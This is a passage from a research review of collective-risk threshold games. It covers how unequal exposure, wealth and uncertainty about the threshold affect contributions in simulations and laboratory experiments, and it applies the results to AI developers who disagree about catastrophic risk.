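Agents learn the same behaviour whether they differ in their actual exposure to risk or only in how they perceive it, but their losses differ. In the exposure version, Merhej and colleagues found that the population's remaining wealth changed little until δ reached 0.5, because agents at low risk contributed less and seldom lost wealth when the group missed its target. In the extreme case, the safe half kept all its wealth and the endangered half kept 49 per cent.

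In the perception version, remaining wealth fell as δ grew, and both halves lost about equally. The unworried kept the money they would have contributed, but in a failed group they suffered the disaster as often as anyone else. Total wealth is still similar in the two versions at the most extreme differences, because the average agent faces a 50 per cent risk in both. At the reported rates, the population would keep about 87 per cent of its wealth without disagreement and about 72 per cent with the most extreme disagreement about a common risk. The incentives paper reports 74 per cent for equally extreme differences in exposure.

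This similarity between the halves depends on the two kinds of agent mixing. Nearly every group contains both kinds, and fewer than 2 per cent contain only unworried agents. In other simulations, Merhej and colleagues made agents more likely to play with others who shared their perception of the risk. Contribution rates hardly changed, but success rates and wealth rose for worried agents and fell for unworried ones.

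Sorting may also prevent more disasters overall. If agents contributing 58 per cent of the time played only with one another, about 79 per cent of their groups would reach the target. Almost none of the unworried groups would, so about 40 per cent of all groups would succeed, compared with 27 per cent when groups are mixed. Total contributions would be the same in both cases. This benefit exists only where each group faces its own disaster, so developers who fear a worldwide catastrophe can't escape it by cooperating only with those who share their fear.

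### When wealth differs as well

The perception paper also divides wealth unequally, giving half of it to the richest 20 per cent of agents. A rich agent's contribution covers 83 per cent of the target and a poor agent's about 20 per cent. The unequal split left total contributions almost unchanged but could double the failure rate. About a quarter of the groups contained only poor agents, and five of them had to contribute to reach the target. Groups with several rich agents often collected more than they needed.

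When the rich also perceived the higher risk, a δ of 0.1 again made no noticeable difference at average risks of 0.3 or more. At an average risk of 0.5, unequal wealth lowered target achievement by 20 per cent when everyone perceived the same risk, but this gap shrank as the disagreement grew, until only the disagreement affected target achievement. Total contributions were the same with and without wealth inequality.

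That last result may be largely due to the design. The worried agents held half of the population's wealth in both cases, and inequality only concentrated that half among fewer agents. In equilibrium theory, it matters whether the worried or the sceptics hold most of the money, but these simulations do not test either case. Merhej and colleagues also varied group size, at a common risk of 0.3. Without inequality, success fell from 85 per cent in pairs to about 40 per cent in groups of 20. They did not vary group size in the simulations with disagreement, which would have helped show whether disagreement matters more among nine developers than among three.

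### Paying the unworried to contribute

Agents that see no danger aren't free-riding in the usual sense, since they expect no loss if the group fails. The incentives paper tests paying them to contribute. Whenever a group reaches the target, each high-risk agent hands over 20 per cent of its original wealth, twice the cost of contributing. Only the group's low-risk contributors receive this money, which they split equally.

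Merhej and colleagues tested the scheme in the most extreme case, with r and δ at 0.5.

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk agents contribute | 58% | about 50% |
| Low-risk agents contribute | almost never | almost always |
| Groups that reach the target | 27% | 96% |
| Wealth kept by high-risk agents | 49% | 72% |
| Wealth kept by low-risk agents | 100% | 109% |
| Wealth kept by the whole population | 74% | 90% |

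Both halves ended up better off, and the population reached the target more often than one with no differences in risk, which did so 80 per cent of the time. The high-risk agents could not have achieved this alone, because even if they had all always contributed, about a third of the groups would have had fewer than three of them and failed.

These payments go from worried players to unworried ones, on condition that the unworried players contribute. The equivalent among AI developers would be a worried company paying a less worried one to test its models for longer or release them later. When more effort gradually lowers the danger, the transfers that help go from sceptics to worried players instead.

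The simulation assumes that an agreement already exists, and Merhej and colleagues say that they did not study how one could arise. High-risk agents cannot refuse to pay, although each would prefer that the others pay, so the payments raise a second free-rider problem that the model leaves out. Merhej and colleagues recommend the scheme for countries that underestimate climate change, on the grounds that education works slowly, but they did not test it on agents with mistaken perceptions.

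### How far to trust the learning rule

The agents in these simulations learn from repeated disasters, which is impossible when a disaster can happen only once. At a common risk of 0.5, with one group in five missing the target, an agent experiences about 3,000 disasters in 30,000 games.

The simulations make an agent believe that the risk is r − δ by exposing it to disasters at that rate throughout its training. They apply the true risk only afterwards, to calculate how much wealth each half would keep. An unworried agent therefore has thousands of games of evidence for its mistaken estimate. If it trained at the true rate, it would have the same experience as the other agents and the disagreement would disappear. The simulations thus describe people who never see evidence against their own estimates. That may fit developers who disagree about an event that has never happened, but those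 developers would have formed their estimates by reasoning, not by trial and error.

Merhej and colleagues chose the Roth-Erev rule because it has described human behaviour well in other social dilemmas. It does so partly because its learners change more slowly as they gain experience. In the version these papers use, learners do not slow down in this way. A disaster after holding back more than triples an agent's odds of contributing, whether it happens in the agent's first game or its 30,000th.

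Merhej and colleagues point out that the learned strategies are also not equilibria, and add that a single agent would always do best by holding back if the others kept to what they had learned. Their figures contradict this second claim for the endangered half in the extreme case. If an agent's five partners each contribute 30 per cent of the time, its group has a 47 per cent chance of reaching the target if the agent contributes and a 16 per cent chance if it doesn't. An agent certain to be hit by the disaster would expect to keep 57 per cent of its wealth by contributing and 41 per cent by holding back, yet these agents held back in two games out of five.

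A comparison in the workshop paper gives a similar result. Merhej and colleagues treated each half as a single player that chooses one contribution rate for all its members, and calculated the equilibrium between the two. The high-risk half contributed far more in that equilibrium than the learning agents did, which widened the gap between the two halves' contributions. Once δ passed 0.2, preserving the most wealth for the whole population also required the low-risk half to contribute more than it would choose to.

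If agents simply chose the action with the higher payoff, extreme disagreement would still reduce contributions, but by about a quarter rather than half. On the same logarithmic scale and at a common risk of 0.5, the population has a stable equilibrium in which 66 per cent contribute and 89 per cent of groups succeed. When half the agents face certain disaster and the other half face no risk, all of the first half contribute and none of the second, so contributions fall to 50 per cent and group success to 66 per cent.

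Milder disagreement, however, reduces contributions more among these calculating agents than among the learners. Contributions fall from 66 to 61 per cent at a δ of 0.1, reach 50 per cent by 0.3 and then stay level. The less worried agents drop out early because they can count on the others, and the more worried cannot make up the shortfall because they already contribute every time. Fixed contributions impose this limit, as in the all-or-nothing cases in equilibrium theory. None of the three papers lets an agent give more than 10 per cent of its wealth.

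*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ran the ten-round game with groups of AI language models, which received the rules and the history of contributions as text. Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where Merhej's agents had almost stopped contributing. Several models could work out which plan paid better at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced what most of them gave at zero risk. All the players in a group faced the same stated risk, so the experiment does not test disagreement. But if players contribute about the same amount whatever the risk, differing estimates would have little effect on the total.

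### Other models of unequal risk

The asymmetry between worried and unworried players also appears without the Roth-Erev rule. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) studied pairs of one rich and one poor player. Rich and poor players belong to separate populations, and successful strategies spread within each. They worked out the stable contributions when risk falls linearly with the pair's total contribution, but falls faster for the rich player.

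Their formulas also cover two players with equal wealth. If the risk falls equally fast for both, each contributes a third of their wealth. If it falls at least four times as fast for one of them, that player contributes nothing and the other contributes half. The increase by the player at greater risk, a sixth of their wealth, makes up for only half of the safer player's cut. Both players are making the best choice for themselves, so faulty learning doesn't explain the drop in total contributions. But this example lowers one player's risk without raising the other's, so part of the drop reflects a lower average risk.

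Unequal wealth can raise or lower total contributions in this model, depending on whether the rich player remains worried about the risk. Suppose the rich player has four times as much wealth as the poor one. When the risk falls equally fast for both, the rich player contributes half their wealth and the poor player nothing, so the pair contributes 40 per cent of its combined wealth, compared with 33 per cent for a pair with equal wealth. When the risk falls five times as fast for the rich player, the unequal pair contributes 20 per cent and the equal pair 25 per cent.

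Abou Chakra and colleagues also varied when the disaster could strike. Waiting worked well only when players knew the date of a single possible loss and the risk dropped sharply at a threshold. If losses could recur or come at an unknown time, players who contributed early did better, including in pairs with unequal wealth and unequal losses.

Perceived risk can also change during a simulation. In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024), it falls as more groups reach their targets, and it can fall at different speeds for rich and poor countries. If cooperation slips, perceived risk rises again and restores it. The simulated population spent most of its time near a point where about 83 per cent of rich countries and 78 per cent of poor ones contributed, while perceived risk was below 10 per cent. A fixed risk would have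 had to be above 25 per cent for similar success.

The success rate depended almost entirely on how quickly the rich countries' perception of risk fell, and hardly at all on how quickly the poor countries' did. When countries imitated only others of their own wealth class, success also dropped by a quarter and most poor countries stopped contributing. Such a correcting mechanism could limit the harm from disagreement among developers, but only if they can see how close they are to failure.

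Random variation in perception has a different effect from lasting disagreement. *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games* (Amaral and Javarone, 2020) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played two-player games with its neighbours and tended to copy those who did better. To represent changing perceptions of risk and reward, the simulation added small random amounts to the payoffs, averaging zero and redrawn for every interaction. This mostly raised cooperation, and some cooperation survived where it would otherwise have disappeared, though one version lowered it over a narrow range of payoffs. On the grid, cooperators with a run of good luck could support their neighbours, but the effect was small in a population without neighbourhoods. The result is limited evidence about companies whose leaders hold the same view for years, because no agent stayed sceptical for long and the games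 had no collective target that agents could fail to meet.

Players who agree on the risk may still differ in how much of it they will accept. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, the risk varies at random between 0 and 100 per cent. Some agents always contribute, some never do, and others pay to learn the current risk and contribute only if it exceeds a tolerance level. Compared with a population without them, these informed agents raised contributions and target achievement when their tolerance was low. They lowered both when it was high, because they usually found the risk acceptable and did not contribute.

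## Experiments with people who face unequal losses

Merhej's simulated learners responded only to losses they had already suffered, whereas people in a laboratory know the odds before they play and also care about fairness. In a 2021 experiment published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, Waichman and colleagues tested how groups of people behave when some members stand to lose more than others. These groups reached the target more often than groups of identical players, although the researchers had expected them to do worse.

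### Unequal losses around a fixed average

The players, 510 students in Kiel and Rostock, played a version of the 40-euro game with the same group size and target. In each round a player could pay up to a tenth of their endowment. If the group missed the target, there was a two-thirds chance of a disaster that took part of what each player had left. It took 75 per cent from each player in groups of identical players. In groups with unequal losses, it took 90 per cent from three players and 60 per cent from the other three. Two further treatments made wealth unequal, and one of them also had unequal losses.

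| Treatment | Endowments | Share lost in a disaster | Groups that reached the target | Average total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 40 euros each | 75% | 8 of 21 (38%) | 99 euros |
| Unequal losses | 40 euros each | Three lose 90%, three lose 60% | 14 of 21 (67%) | 105 euros |
| Unequal wealth | Three hold 48 euros, three hold 32 | 75% | 12 of 21 (57%) | 100 euros |
| Unequal wealth and losses | Three hold 48 euros, three hold 32 | Richer players lose 60%, poorer players lose 90% | 13 of 22 (59%) | 99 euros |

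The evidence that unequal losses helped is weak. Waichman and colleagues report a p-value of 0.06 for the difference between 38 and 67 per cent, and they found no significant difference between any other two treatments. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 0.12. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of 57 percentage points, but less compatible with a large harmful effect.

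Total contributions hardly differed. (The last column combines the averages that Waichman and colleagues give separately for successful and failed groups.) Groups with unequal losses tended either to complete the fund or to give up early, and those that failed had contributed 67 euros on average. Failed groups of identical players had contributed 84 euros, often because they kept contributing until late in the game. Unequal losses therefore affected how often groups completed the fund more than how much they contributed.

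### Why the groups shared the cost equally

Most groups divided the cost differently from what equilibrium theory predicts. A selfish, risk-neutral player pays at most 24 euros if a disaster would take 90 per cent and at most 16 if it would take 60. The six players' limits add up to exactly 120 euros, so a group of such players can reach the target only if everyone pays their limit. The more exposed players would then pay 60 per cent of the total, but in successful groups they paid 52 per cent on average. Eight of the 14 successful groups split the cost roughly equally, and five came closer to the predicted division.

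A less exposed player who pays an equal share of 20 euros keeps 20, but would keep 24 on average if nobody paid and the group failed. Risk aversion does not explain the choice to pay. Waichman and colleagues calculate that, for players whose satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, equal shares are an equilibrium only if the loss rates lie between about 68 and 82 per cent.

Waichman and colleagues explain the result by treating equal shares as a focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. In the first round, half of the players with unequal losses and half of the identical players paid exactly 2 euros, the equal share for one round. None of the players with unequal losses paid the amount theory predicts, 2.40 euros for the more exposed and 1.60 for the less exposed. Players seem to have reasoned that once the group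 reached the target, nobody would lose anything and their different loss rates would no longer matter.

That explains why unequal losses did no harm. They might also have helped, and Waichman and colleagues suggest this is because they made players more forgiving. Among identical players, anyone who pays less than an equal share is plainly free-riding, and the others are reluctant to make up the difference. When a player who has less to lose pays too little, the others can see a reason for it, and some will make up the difference.

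Results from the last round fit this explanation. Before that round, 13 groups of identical players could still reach the target, and five of them failed. Of the 16 groups with unequal losses that could still reach it, two failed. But the comparison involves only a few groups, and Waichman and colleagues came up with the explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that identical players would do best because the fair share was so obvious.

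The less exposed players largely determined whether a group succeeded. In the first round, the more exposed players paid similar amounts in groups that later succeeded and groups that later failed, while the less exposed players paid considerably more in the groups that succeeded. When wealth was unequal, the richer players' first payments predicted success in the same way. If developers behave like these students, contributions will vary most among the companies that stand to lose least, and more worried rivals will not make up the shortfall when those companies contribute little.

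The stakes also affected how much groups with identical and non-identical members could differ. Waichman and colleagues chose the numbers so that the limits add up to exactly the target, which meant risk-neutral players were no better off if their group succeeded than if nobody paid. In a pilot study they had made success clearly more profitable, and nearly every group succeeded whether or not its members were identical. Moderate inequality in losses may therefore matter only when preventing the disaster is barely worth the cost.

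### How far apart the players were

The experiment tested only a small difference in risk, which may explain why it appears to contradict Merhej's simulations, in which differences in risk lowered both contributions and success. A two-thirds chance of losing 90 per cent is an expected loss of 0.6 of a player's remaining money, and a two-thirds chance of losing 60 per cent is an expected loss of 0.4. The average r is therefore 0.5 and the spread δ is 0.1, which gives a relative diversity of 0.2. At that level the simulations also showed no significant effect. Success in the simulations fell sharply only when half the agents faced no risk, whereas every player in the experiment risked losing at least 60 per cent of their remaining money.

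With 21 groups per treatment, the experiment could have detected a fall as large as the simulated one from 80 to 27 per cent, but not the fall of roughly one or two percentage points that the learning rule implies at a relative diversity of 0.2. The results are therefore consistent with the simulations for small differences, but the experiment did not test their prediction for extreme ones.

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025), in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, used a somewhat wider gap. They recruited 164 people online and put them in groups of four, with 10 pounds each and a target of 24. If the group failed, two members had a 50 per cent chance of losing their remaining money and two had a 90 per cent chance, a relative diversity of 0.29. In some groups a lottery decided who faced the lower risk, and in others the two players who had scored highest on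 an arithmetic task faced it.

| | Lottery decided who was safer | Arithmetic scores decided who was safer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Average paid by a player at 50% risk | £5.62 | £4.74 |
| Average paid by a player at 90% risk | £6.00 | £5.08 |
| Average total per group | about £23.20 | about £19.60 |

Players at 90 per cent risk paid only about 7 per cent more than players at 50 per cent, and the difference was not significant. The reason for the inequality had a much larger effect. When players had earned their level of risk, both types paid less from the first round, and success fell by nearly half. Malthouse and colleagues had planned for 12 groups per treatment and added more ten months later, which makes the p-value of 0.019 for the difference in success somewhat less reliable. They also had no groups in which everyone faced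 the same risk, so their experiment cannot show whether unequal risk helps or harms.

Before the game, Malthouse and colleagues asked each player what the two types ought to pay. The most common answer was 6 pounds for both, an equal share. On average, players said the safer type should pay slightly more than the more endangered type, the opposite of what one would expect from selfish players. But they also thought, on average, that their own type should pay about 30 pence less than the other type. If everyone had paid the average amount players considered fair, a group would have collected less than 22 pounds and missed the target.

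In both experiments, people mostly ignored moderate differences in exposure and aimed for equal shares. This did not cost the less exposed players much. In the German experiment, an equal share exceeded their selfish limit by 4 euros out of 40. In the online experiment, the limit at 50 per cent risk was 5 pounds and the equal share was 6, so the excess was again a tenth of the endowment. In the original 40-euro game, a player who put the risk at 10 per cent would have a limit of 4 euros, and an equal share of 20 would exceed it by two fifths of the endowment. Players may not be willing to exceed their limit by that much for the sake of fairness.

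Two other experiments that Malthouse and colleagues review also had mixed results. They report that groups in a threshold game by Reindl (2022) succeeded equally often with equal and unequal vulnerability, but the more vulnerable players contributed more. In a bargaining game by Mahajan and colleagues (2022), unequal vulnerability made agreement less likely, although the less vulnerable players did not exploit their partners. Unequal vulnerability may hinder cooperation more when people have to agree explicitly on who pays than when they can simply start contributing.

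### When the rich have less to fear

Combining unequal risk with unequal wealth produced a much worse result. Waichman and colleagues compare their findings with those of Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013), who gave groups of six a total of 240 units of money and a target of 120. In the equal groups, each player held 40 units and faced the same probability of loss as the others in the group, which was 80 per cent in half of these groups and 70 per cent in the rest. In the other treatments, two rich players held 80 units each and four poor players held 20 each.

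| Treatment | Probability of loss for the rich | Probability of loss for the poor | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth and risk | 80% or 70% for everyone | 80% or 70% for everyone | 7 of 8 (87%) |
| Unequal wealth only | 80% or 70% | 80% or 70% | 5 of 8 (62%) |
| Rich at greater risk | 95% or 90% | 65% or 50% | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Poor at greater risk | 65% or 50% | 95% or 90% | 1 of 8 (12%) |

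The three upper rows do not differ significantly, but the drop in the bottom row is statistically significant (p = 0.002), even with only eight groups. The rich players caused most of the drop. They gave 56 per cent of their money when only wealth was unequal and 36 per cent when the poor bore more of the risk. At 36 per cent, the two rich players would contribute about 58 units, and the four poor players would have to give 62 of their 80 to complete the fund. Four of the seven groups that failed still collected more than 100 units, so many players lost money even though their group had nearly reached the target.

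This arrangement resembles the case in equilibrium theory in which the sceptics hold most of the money, but theory does not predict the collapse. With the poor at greater risk, the most that selfish players would pay (their limits) adds up to 180 units in half of the groups and 152 in the other half, well above the target of 120. Each rich player could have paid half of their money without exceeding their limit. In the German groups with both kinds of inequality, the limits add up to only 115 euros, so selfish, risk-neutral players could not have reached 120, but 59 per cent of those groups did.

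The two experiments differ greatly in how unequal the players were. If neither had paid anything, a rich player in a failed German group could expect to keep 2.25 times as much as a poor one. In the groups of Burton-Chellew and colleagues, the ratio was between 20 and 28, because the rich started with four times as much and were much more likely to keep it. The German players seem to have ignored their unequal losses when wealth was unequal too. In successful groups, the richer half paid 60 per cent of the total, in proportion to their wealth, whether or not losses differed. With a ratio of 20 or more, the rich may have found it much harder to see the disaster as a shared problem.

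Carpenter and Kreitmair (2023), in *Wealth and risk heterogeneity effects in community-based wildlife management*, found almost the reverse pattern. They modelled communities that help protect wildlife, where some members are more likely than others to lose livestock or crops to the animals. Players chose whether to contribute, and the benefit grew with every contribution, so there was no target to reach. Cooperation was lower than in groups of identical players when only risk was unequal, when only wealth was unequal, and when the wealthier players faced the higher risk. Groups in which the poorer players faced the higher risk cooperated about as much as groups of identical players.

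This is the clearest experimental evidence that unequal risk can reduce contributions by itself, but it comes from a different problem. Players risked a loss by taking part in the collective effort, not because the group might do too little. It may also matter that the game had no target, so players had no fixed sum to divide and no obvious equal share to contribute. Developers would also have no such share to agree on if safety effort lowers the danger gradually.

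A trial registered in January 2026 addresses the conflict over wealth and risk. In *Heterogeneity and Social Norms in Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, Li and Xie (2026) planned to recruit about 500 people for a threshold game with unequal endowments and unequal loss rates. In half of the treatments, the richer players lose the larger share of their money in a disaster, and in the other half they lose the smaller share. All players also rate how appropriate different ways of dividing the cost are. They do this once, at the end of the session, in two of the six treatments and several times during the session in the other four. In two of those four, they learn the results after each rating. Li and Xie planned to finish by the end of May 2026, but the registry entry contains no results. No treatment has equal loss rates, so the trial can compare the two combinations of wealth and risk but cannot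 show the effect of unequal losses alone.

### Unequal wealth, pledges and transfers

Experimenters have studied unequal wealth more often than unequal risk, and their success rates vary considerably between similar studies. Besides the comparison by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, Waichman and colleagues cite two more. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) created rich and poor players by making some pay 4 euros in each of the first three rounds while the others paid nothing. Brown and Kroll (2017) tried both a fixed probability of loss and one that depended on how much the group had paid.

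| Experiment | Success with equal wealth | Success with unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues | 50% | 20% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed probability of loss | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, probability depends on contributions | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |

Unequal wealth lowered success in two experiments and raised it in the other two. Most of these percentages come from few groups. Tavoni and colleagues had ten per treatment, so a fall from five successes to two could easily be chance. How the inequality arose may also matter. In their experiment, the poor players had lost money to the common fund before anyone could make a choice, and might reasonably have expected the rich to catch up. The few unequal groups that succeeded had removed nearly all the difference in wealth by the end, and early payments by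 the rich were decisive.

Communication had a more consistent effect in that experiment. Tavoni and colleagues let members of some groups announce how much they intended to pay, without binding them to it. These pledges raised success in both equal and unequal groups, and groups did better the more closely their members kept to their pledges. Pledges also lowered total contributions by about 8 to 10 per cent in the groups that failed, perhaps because players learned early that others would not pay. This saves money when contributions below a threshold are wasted, but if every contribution reduced the danger a little, the same drop would leave a failing group less protected.

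Players can also differ in how much it costs them to help. Greiff and Kempa (2023), in *Avoiding Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave poor players a cheaper way of contributing to the target than rich players. Groups were more likely to reach the target when players could vote on transfers from the rich to the poor. The poor used the money to make contributions that would have cost the rich more, and both types ended up with higher payoffs. Greiff and Kempa also tested transfers that players did not have to spend on the target, which may have raised success by about as much but were less cost-efficient.

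These results make the transfers in equilibrium theory and in Merhej's simulations more plausible, because people voted for transfers instead of having them imposed. But the players gained from the transfers because their costs differed, and everyone could see that the money bought more protection when other players spent it. A worried company that wanted to pay a sceptical one to test its models for longer would have to persuade its own shareholders that the payment bought any protection. The transfers Greiff and Kempa tested are more like a company's payments for safety research at an organisation that can do it more cheaply.

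### Known exposure and differing beliefs

In all of the threshold experiments with unequal losses, the researchers told the players their true exposure. If a player stood to lose 60 per cent, that player and the rest of the group knew it. The players therefore had different interests but agreed on the facts. None of these experiments gave people different beliefs about a common risk, as developers have when they face the same possible catastrophe but disagree about its probability.

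Selfish players with fixed risk estimates would behave the same way whether they had less to lose or thought the loss less likely, but the people in these experiments might not, because much of their behaviour depended on what seemed fair and on what they could excuse in others. A player may forgive a smaller contribution from someone who has less to lose, but be less patient with someone who has just as much to lose and is, in the player's view, wrong about the odds. The sceptic may see a request for an equal share as a demand to pay for another person's mistake. Both reactions would make disagreement more harmful than unequal exposure. But equal shares may seem even more natural when everyone faces the same loss, which would make disagreement less harmful.

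Burton-Chellew and colleagues told players that the game was about climate change, and afterwards asked for their views on the subject. Players who were more sceptical about climate change had contributed less. Their scepticism should have been irrelevant, because the experimenters had stated the probability of loss and the contributions paid for no climate protection. This suggests that a general attitude to a danger can affect how much people contribute even when they have been told the probability of loss. The other experiments, by contrast, suggest that people hardly react to moderate differences in that probability.

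But this finding is only a correlation. People who doubt climate change may be less inclined to cooperate for other reasons, such as a distrust of collective projects. Players also answered the questions after the game, so those who had contributed little could have adjusted their answers to match their play. The comparison is between individuals, so it does not show that a group of sceptics and believers collects less than a group whose members all hold the average view.

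An experimenter could test that without deceiving anyone. The computer could decide the loss by drawing a ball from an urn, after showing each player a few sample draws. Some players would see mostly red balls and others mostly white, so they would form different estimates of the same risk. Other groups could see all the samples together and form a common estimate. The experimenter could then compare total contributions between the two kinds of groups when their average estimates were the same. Developers' disagreement would be harder to reproduce, because players who learned what the others had seen would have good reason to revise their estimates, while the heads of AI companies have known each other's views for years and still differ.

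## Experiments in which the risk or the threshold is unknown

In the threshold experiments on unequal losses, players knew both the target and their own odds. AI developers know neither how likely a catastrophe is nor how much safety work would prevent one, which is partly why they disagree. In laboratory experiments, players often contribute far less when they are unsure how much the group must collect, but being unsure how much they stand to lose makes little difference.

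### What one more contribution is worth

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) uses a game that separates uncertainty about the loss from uncertainty about the threshold. Ten players bought chips for a common fund. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each, and every chip bought returned 5 cents to each player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros.

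Suppose that each player buys 15 chips, so the group just reaches the threshold. If any player buys one fewer expensive chip, the group misses it. That player saves 95 cents, after giving up the chip's 5-cent return, but loses 15 euros, so paying is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. One chip changes the outcome only if the threshold happens to lie exactly there, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. The chip therefore reduces the player's expected loss by only 15 cents, and it still costs 95. For a selfish player, this is much like a danger that falls gradually as contributions rise. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range of W chips, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

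15/W ≥ 0.95,

so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide.

Players still have this incentive when the size of the loss is uncertain. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, the average would still be 15 and the group would still need exactly 150 chips. Even the smallest possible loss is nearly twice the 5.25 euros a player could save by buying no chips. Players who expect quite different losses could therefore all still find it worthwhile to buy chips.

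### How groups responded

Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups in each of four treatments, with 400 students in Magdeburg. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. A spinning wheel later determined any uncertain values.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total contributions | Lowest and highest group | Groups that avoided the loss |
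|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | 15 euros | 151.9 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | 10 to 20 euros | 149.1 | 155.5 | 152 and 161 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | 15 euros | 166.3 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | 10 to 20 euros | 167.0 | 79.9 | 44 and 120 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions roughly in half, while uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought more than 100 chips, and even the group that bought the most faced an 80 per cent chance of disaster. About three in ten players bought nothing, as selfish players would have done, and slightly more bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the lower price.

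The uncertain threshold also made pledges unreliable. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged. About four in five contributed less than they had pledged when it was uncertain, and most said they had made their pledges to encourage others. Non-binding pledges had helped groups in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, where the threshold was known.

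Cooperation can collapse abruptly as uncertainty about the threshold grows. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five threshold ranges centred on 150 chips, with ten groups for each. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, contributions were as high as with a known threshold. Four groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, a range just wider than the limit of 15.8 chips, no group avoided the loss.

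The limit equals the loss divided by the net cost of one more unit of effort. If players stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, the limit would be about 158 chips, which is more than the widest range in the experiment. Developers therefore do not necessarily have to know the threshold to within a few per cent. A developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy the whole company might keep contributing despite great uncertainty, but only if a unit of safety work noticeably reduced the danger.

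### Repeated payments and unknown odds

Players in those experiments paid only once. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, studied uncertain thresholds in the ten-round, 40-euro game. If a group missed the threshold, its players always lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. In one treatment, the threshold was 120 euros. In another, it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from 0 to 240. In the third, it could be any of the same values, but the players did not know the odds, a kind of uncertainty economists call ambiguity. One participant, sent to another room, had set those odds by deciding how many balls in a bag would carry each value, without knowing what the balls were for.

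| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first-round contributions | 11.8 euros | 11.6 euros | 10.6 euros |
| Average total contributions | 121.2 euros | 101.4 euros | 83.0 euros |
| Lowest and highest group | 120 and 126 euros | 58 and 122 euros | 26 and 118 euros |
| Groups that paid at least 120 euros | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The fall from 121 to 101 euros does not show that cooperation broke down. With known odds, a group maximises its members' expected money by paying 100 euros, because paying more leaves them less to protect. Selfish players would have paid at most 40 euros. In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, groups would have done best by buying 200 chips, so buying fewer than 80 was a failure to cooperate.

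The further fall to 83 euros is less certain. Contributions varied greatly between the groups that did not know the odds, and a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between these groups and those that knew the odds. Ten groups per treatment are too few to establish that unknown odds lower contributions more than known ones.

Early contributions mattered most when the threshold was uncertain. Among groups with unknown odds, first-round contributions correlated at 0.78 with those in the remaining nine rounds. The group that ended with 26 euros had started with 6, and the one that ended with 118 had started with 14. By contrast, groups that knew the threshold and started slowly paid more later because they could see how much was missing. Forty per cent of players who did not know the odds said they had contributed less than planned because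 others contributed little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold.

Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early payments signal commitment. This is plausible, but the correlation does not prove it, because groups that happen to contain generous people would start high and stay high anyway. If early payments do signal commitment, a few sceptical developers could lower total safety investment by more than the amount they withhold, because others would respond to the slow start by investing less.

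Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, obtained similar results in Australia. Groups contributed 119 dollars on average with a known threshold of 120, and 101.40 when it could lie anywhere between 0 and 240. In two other treatments, the researchers narrowed the range halfway through the game. Narrowing it to between 84 and 156 dollars made no significant difference, but narrowing it to between 108 and 132 raised average contributions to 124.20. Only two of those ten groups reached the 132 dollars (22 per player) that guaranteed success.

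The effect of uncertainty also depends on how much the group needs. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later and larger experiment with 25 groups of five in each treatment and 40 tokens per player. When the expected threshold was 100 tokens, half of the group's money, a range of 50 tokens either way did not significantly lower contributions. When the expected threshold was 150, the same range did lower them, and the share of groups that contributed at least 150 fell from 64 to 28 per cent. Even when the threshold was known, more than a third of the groups failed to raise three quarters of their money. Uncertainty may do little harm if safety requires a small share of developers' resources, but much more if it requires most of them.

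### An experiment in which unknown odds made no difference

Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, tested unknown odds on 1,500 people chosen to represent the Spanish population. Each member of a group of five had 5 euros in a safe that a thief might empty. If the group paid enough for better security, either 5 or 10 euros, the probability of theft fell from 90 to 10 per cent. Some players knew that the two amounts were equally likely, while others knew only that one of them would be required. The researchers also varied whether players knew the exact probability of theft or only a limit on it.

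Average payments were between 2.64 and 2.77 euros in all four treatments. The results rule out a drop of more than about 30 cents from the treatment in which players knew all the odds.

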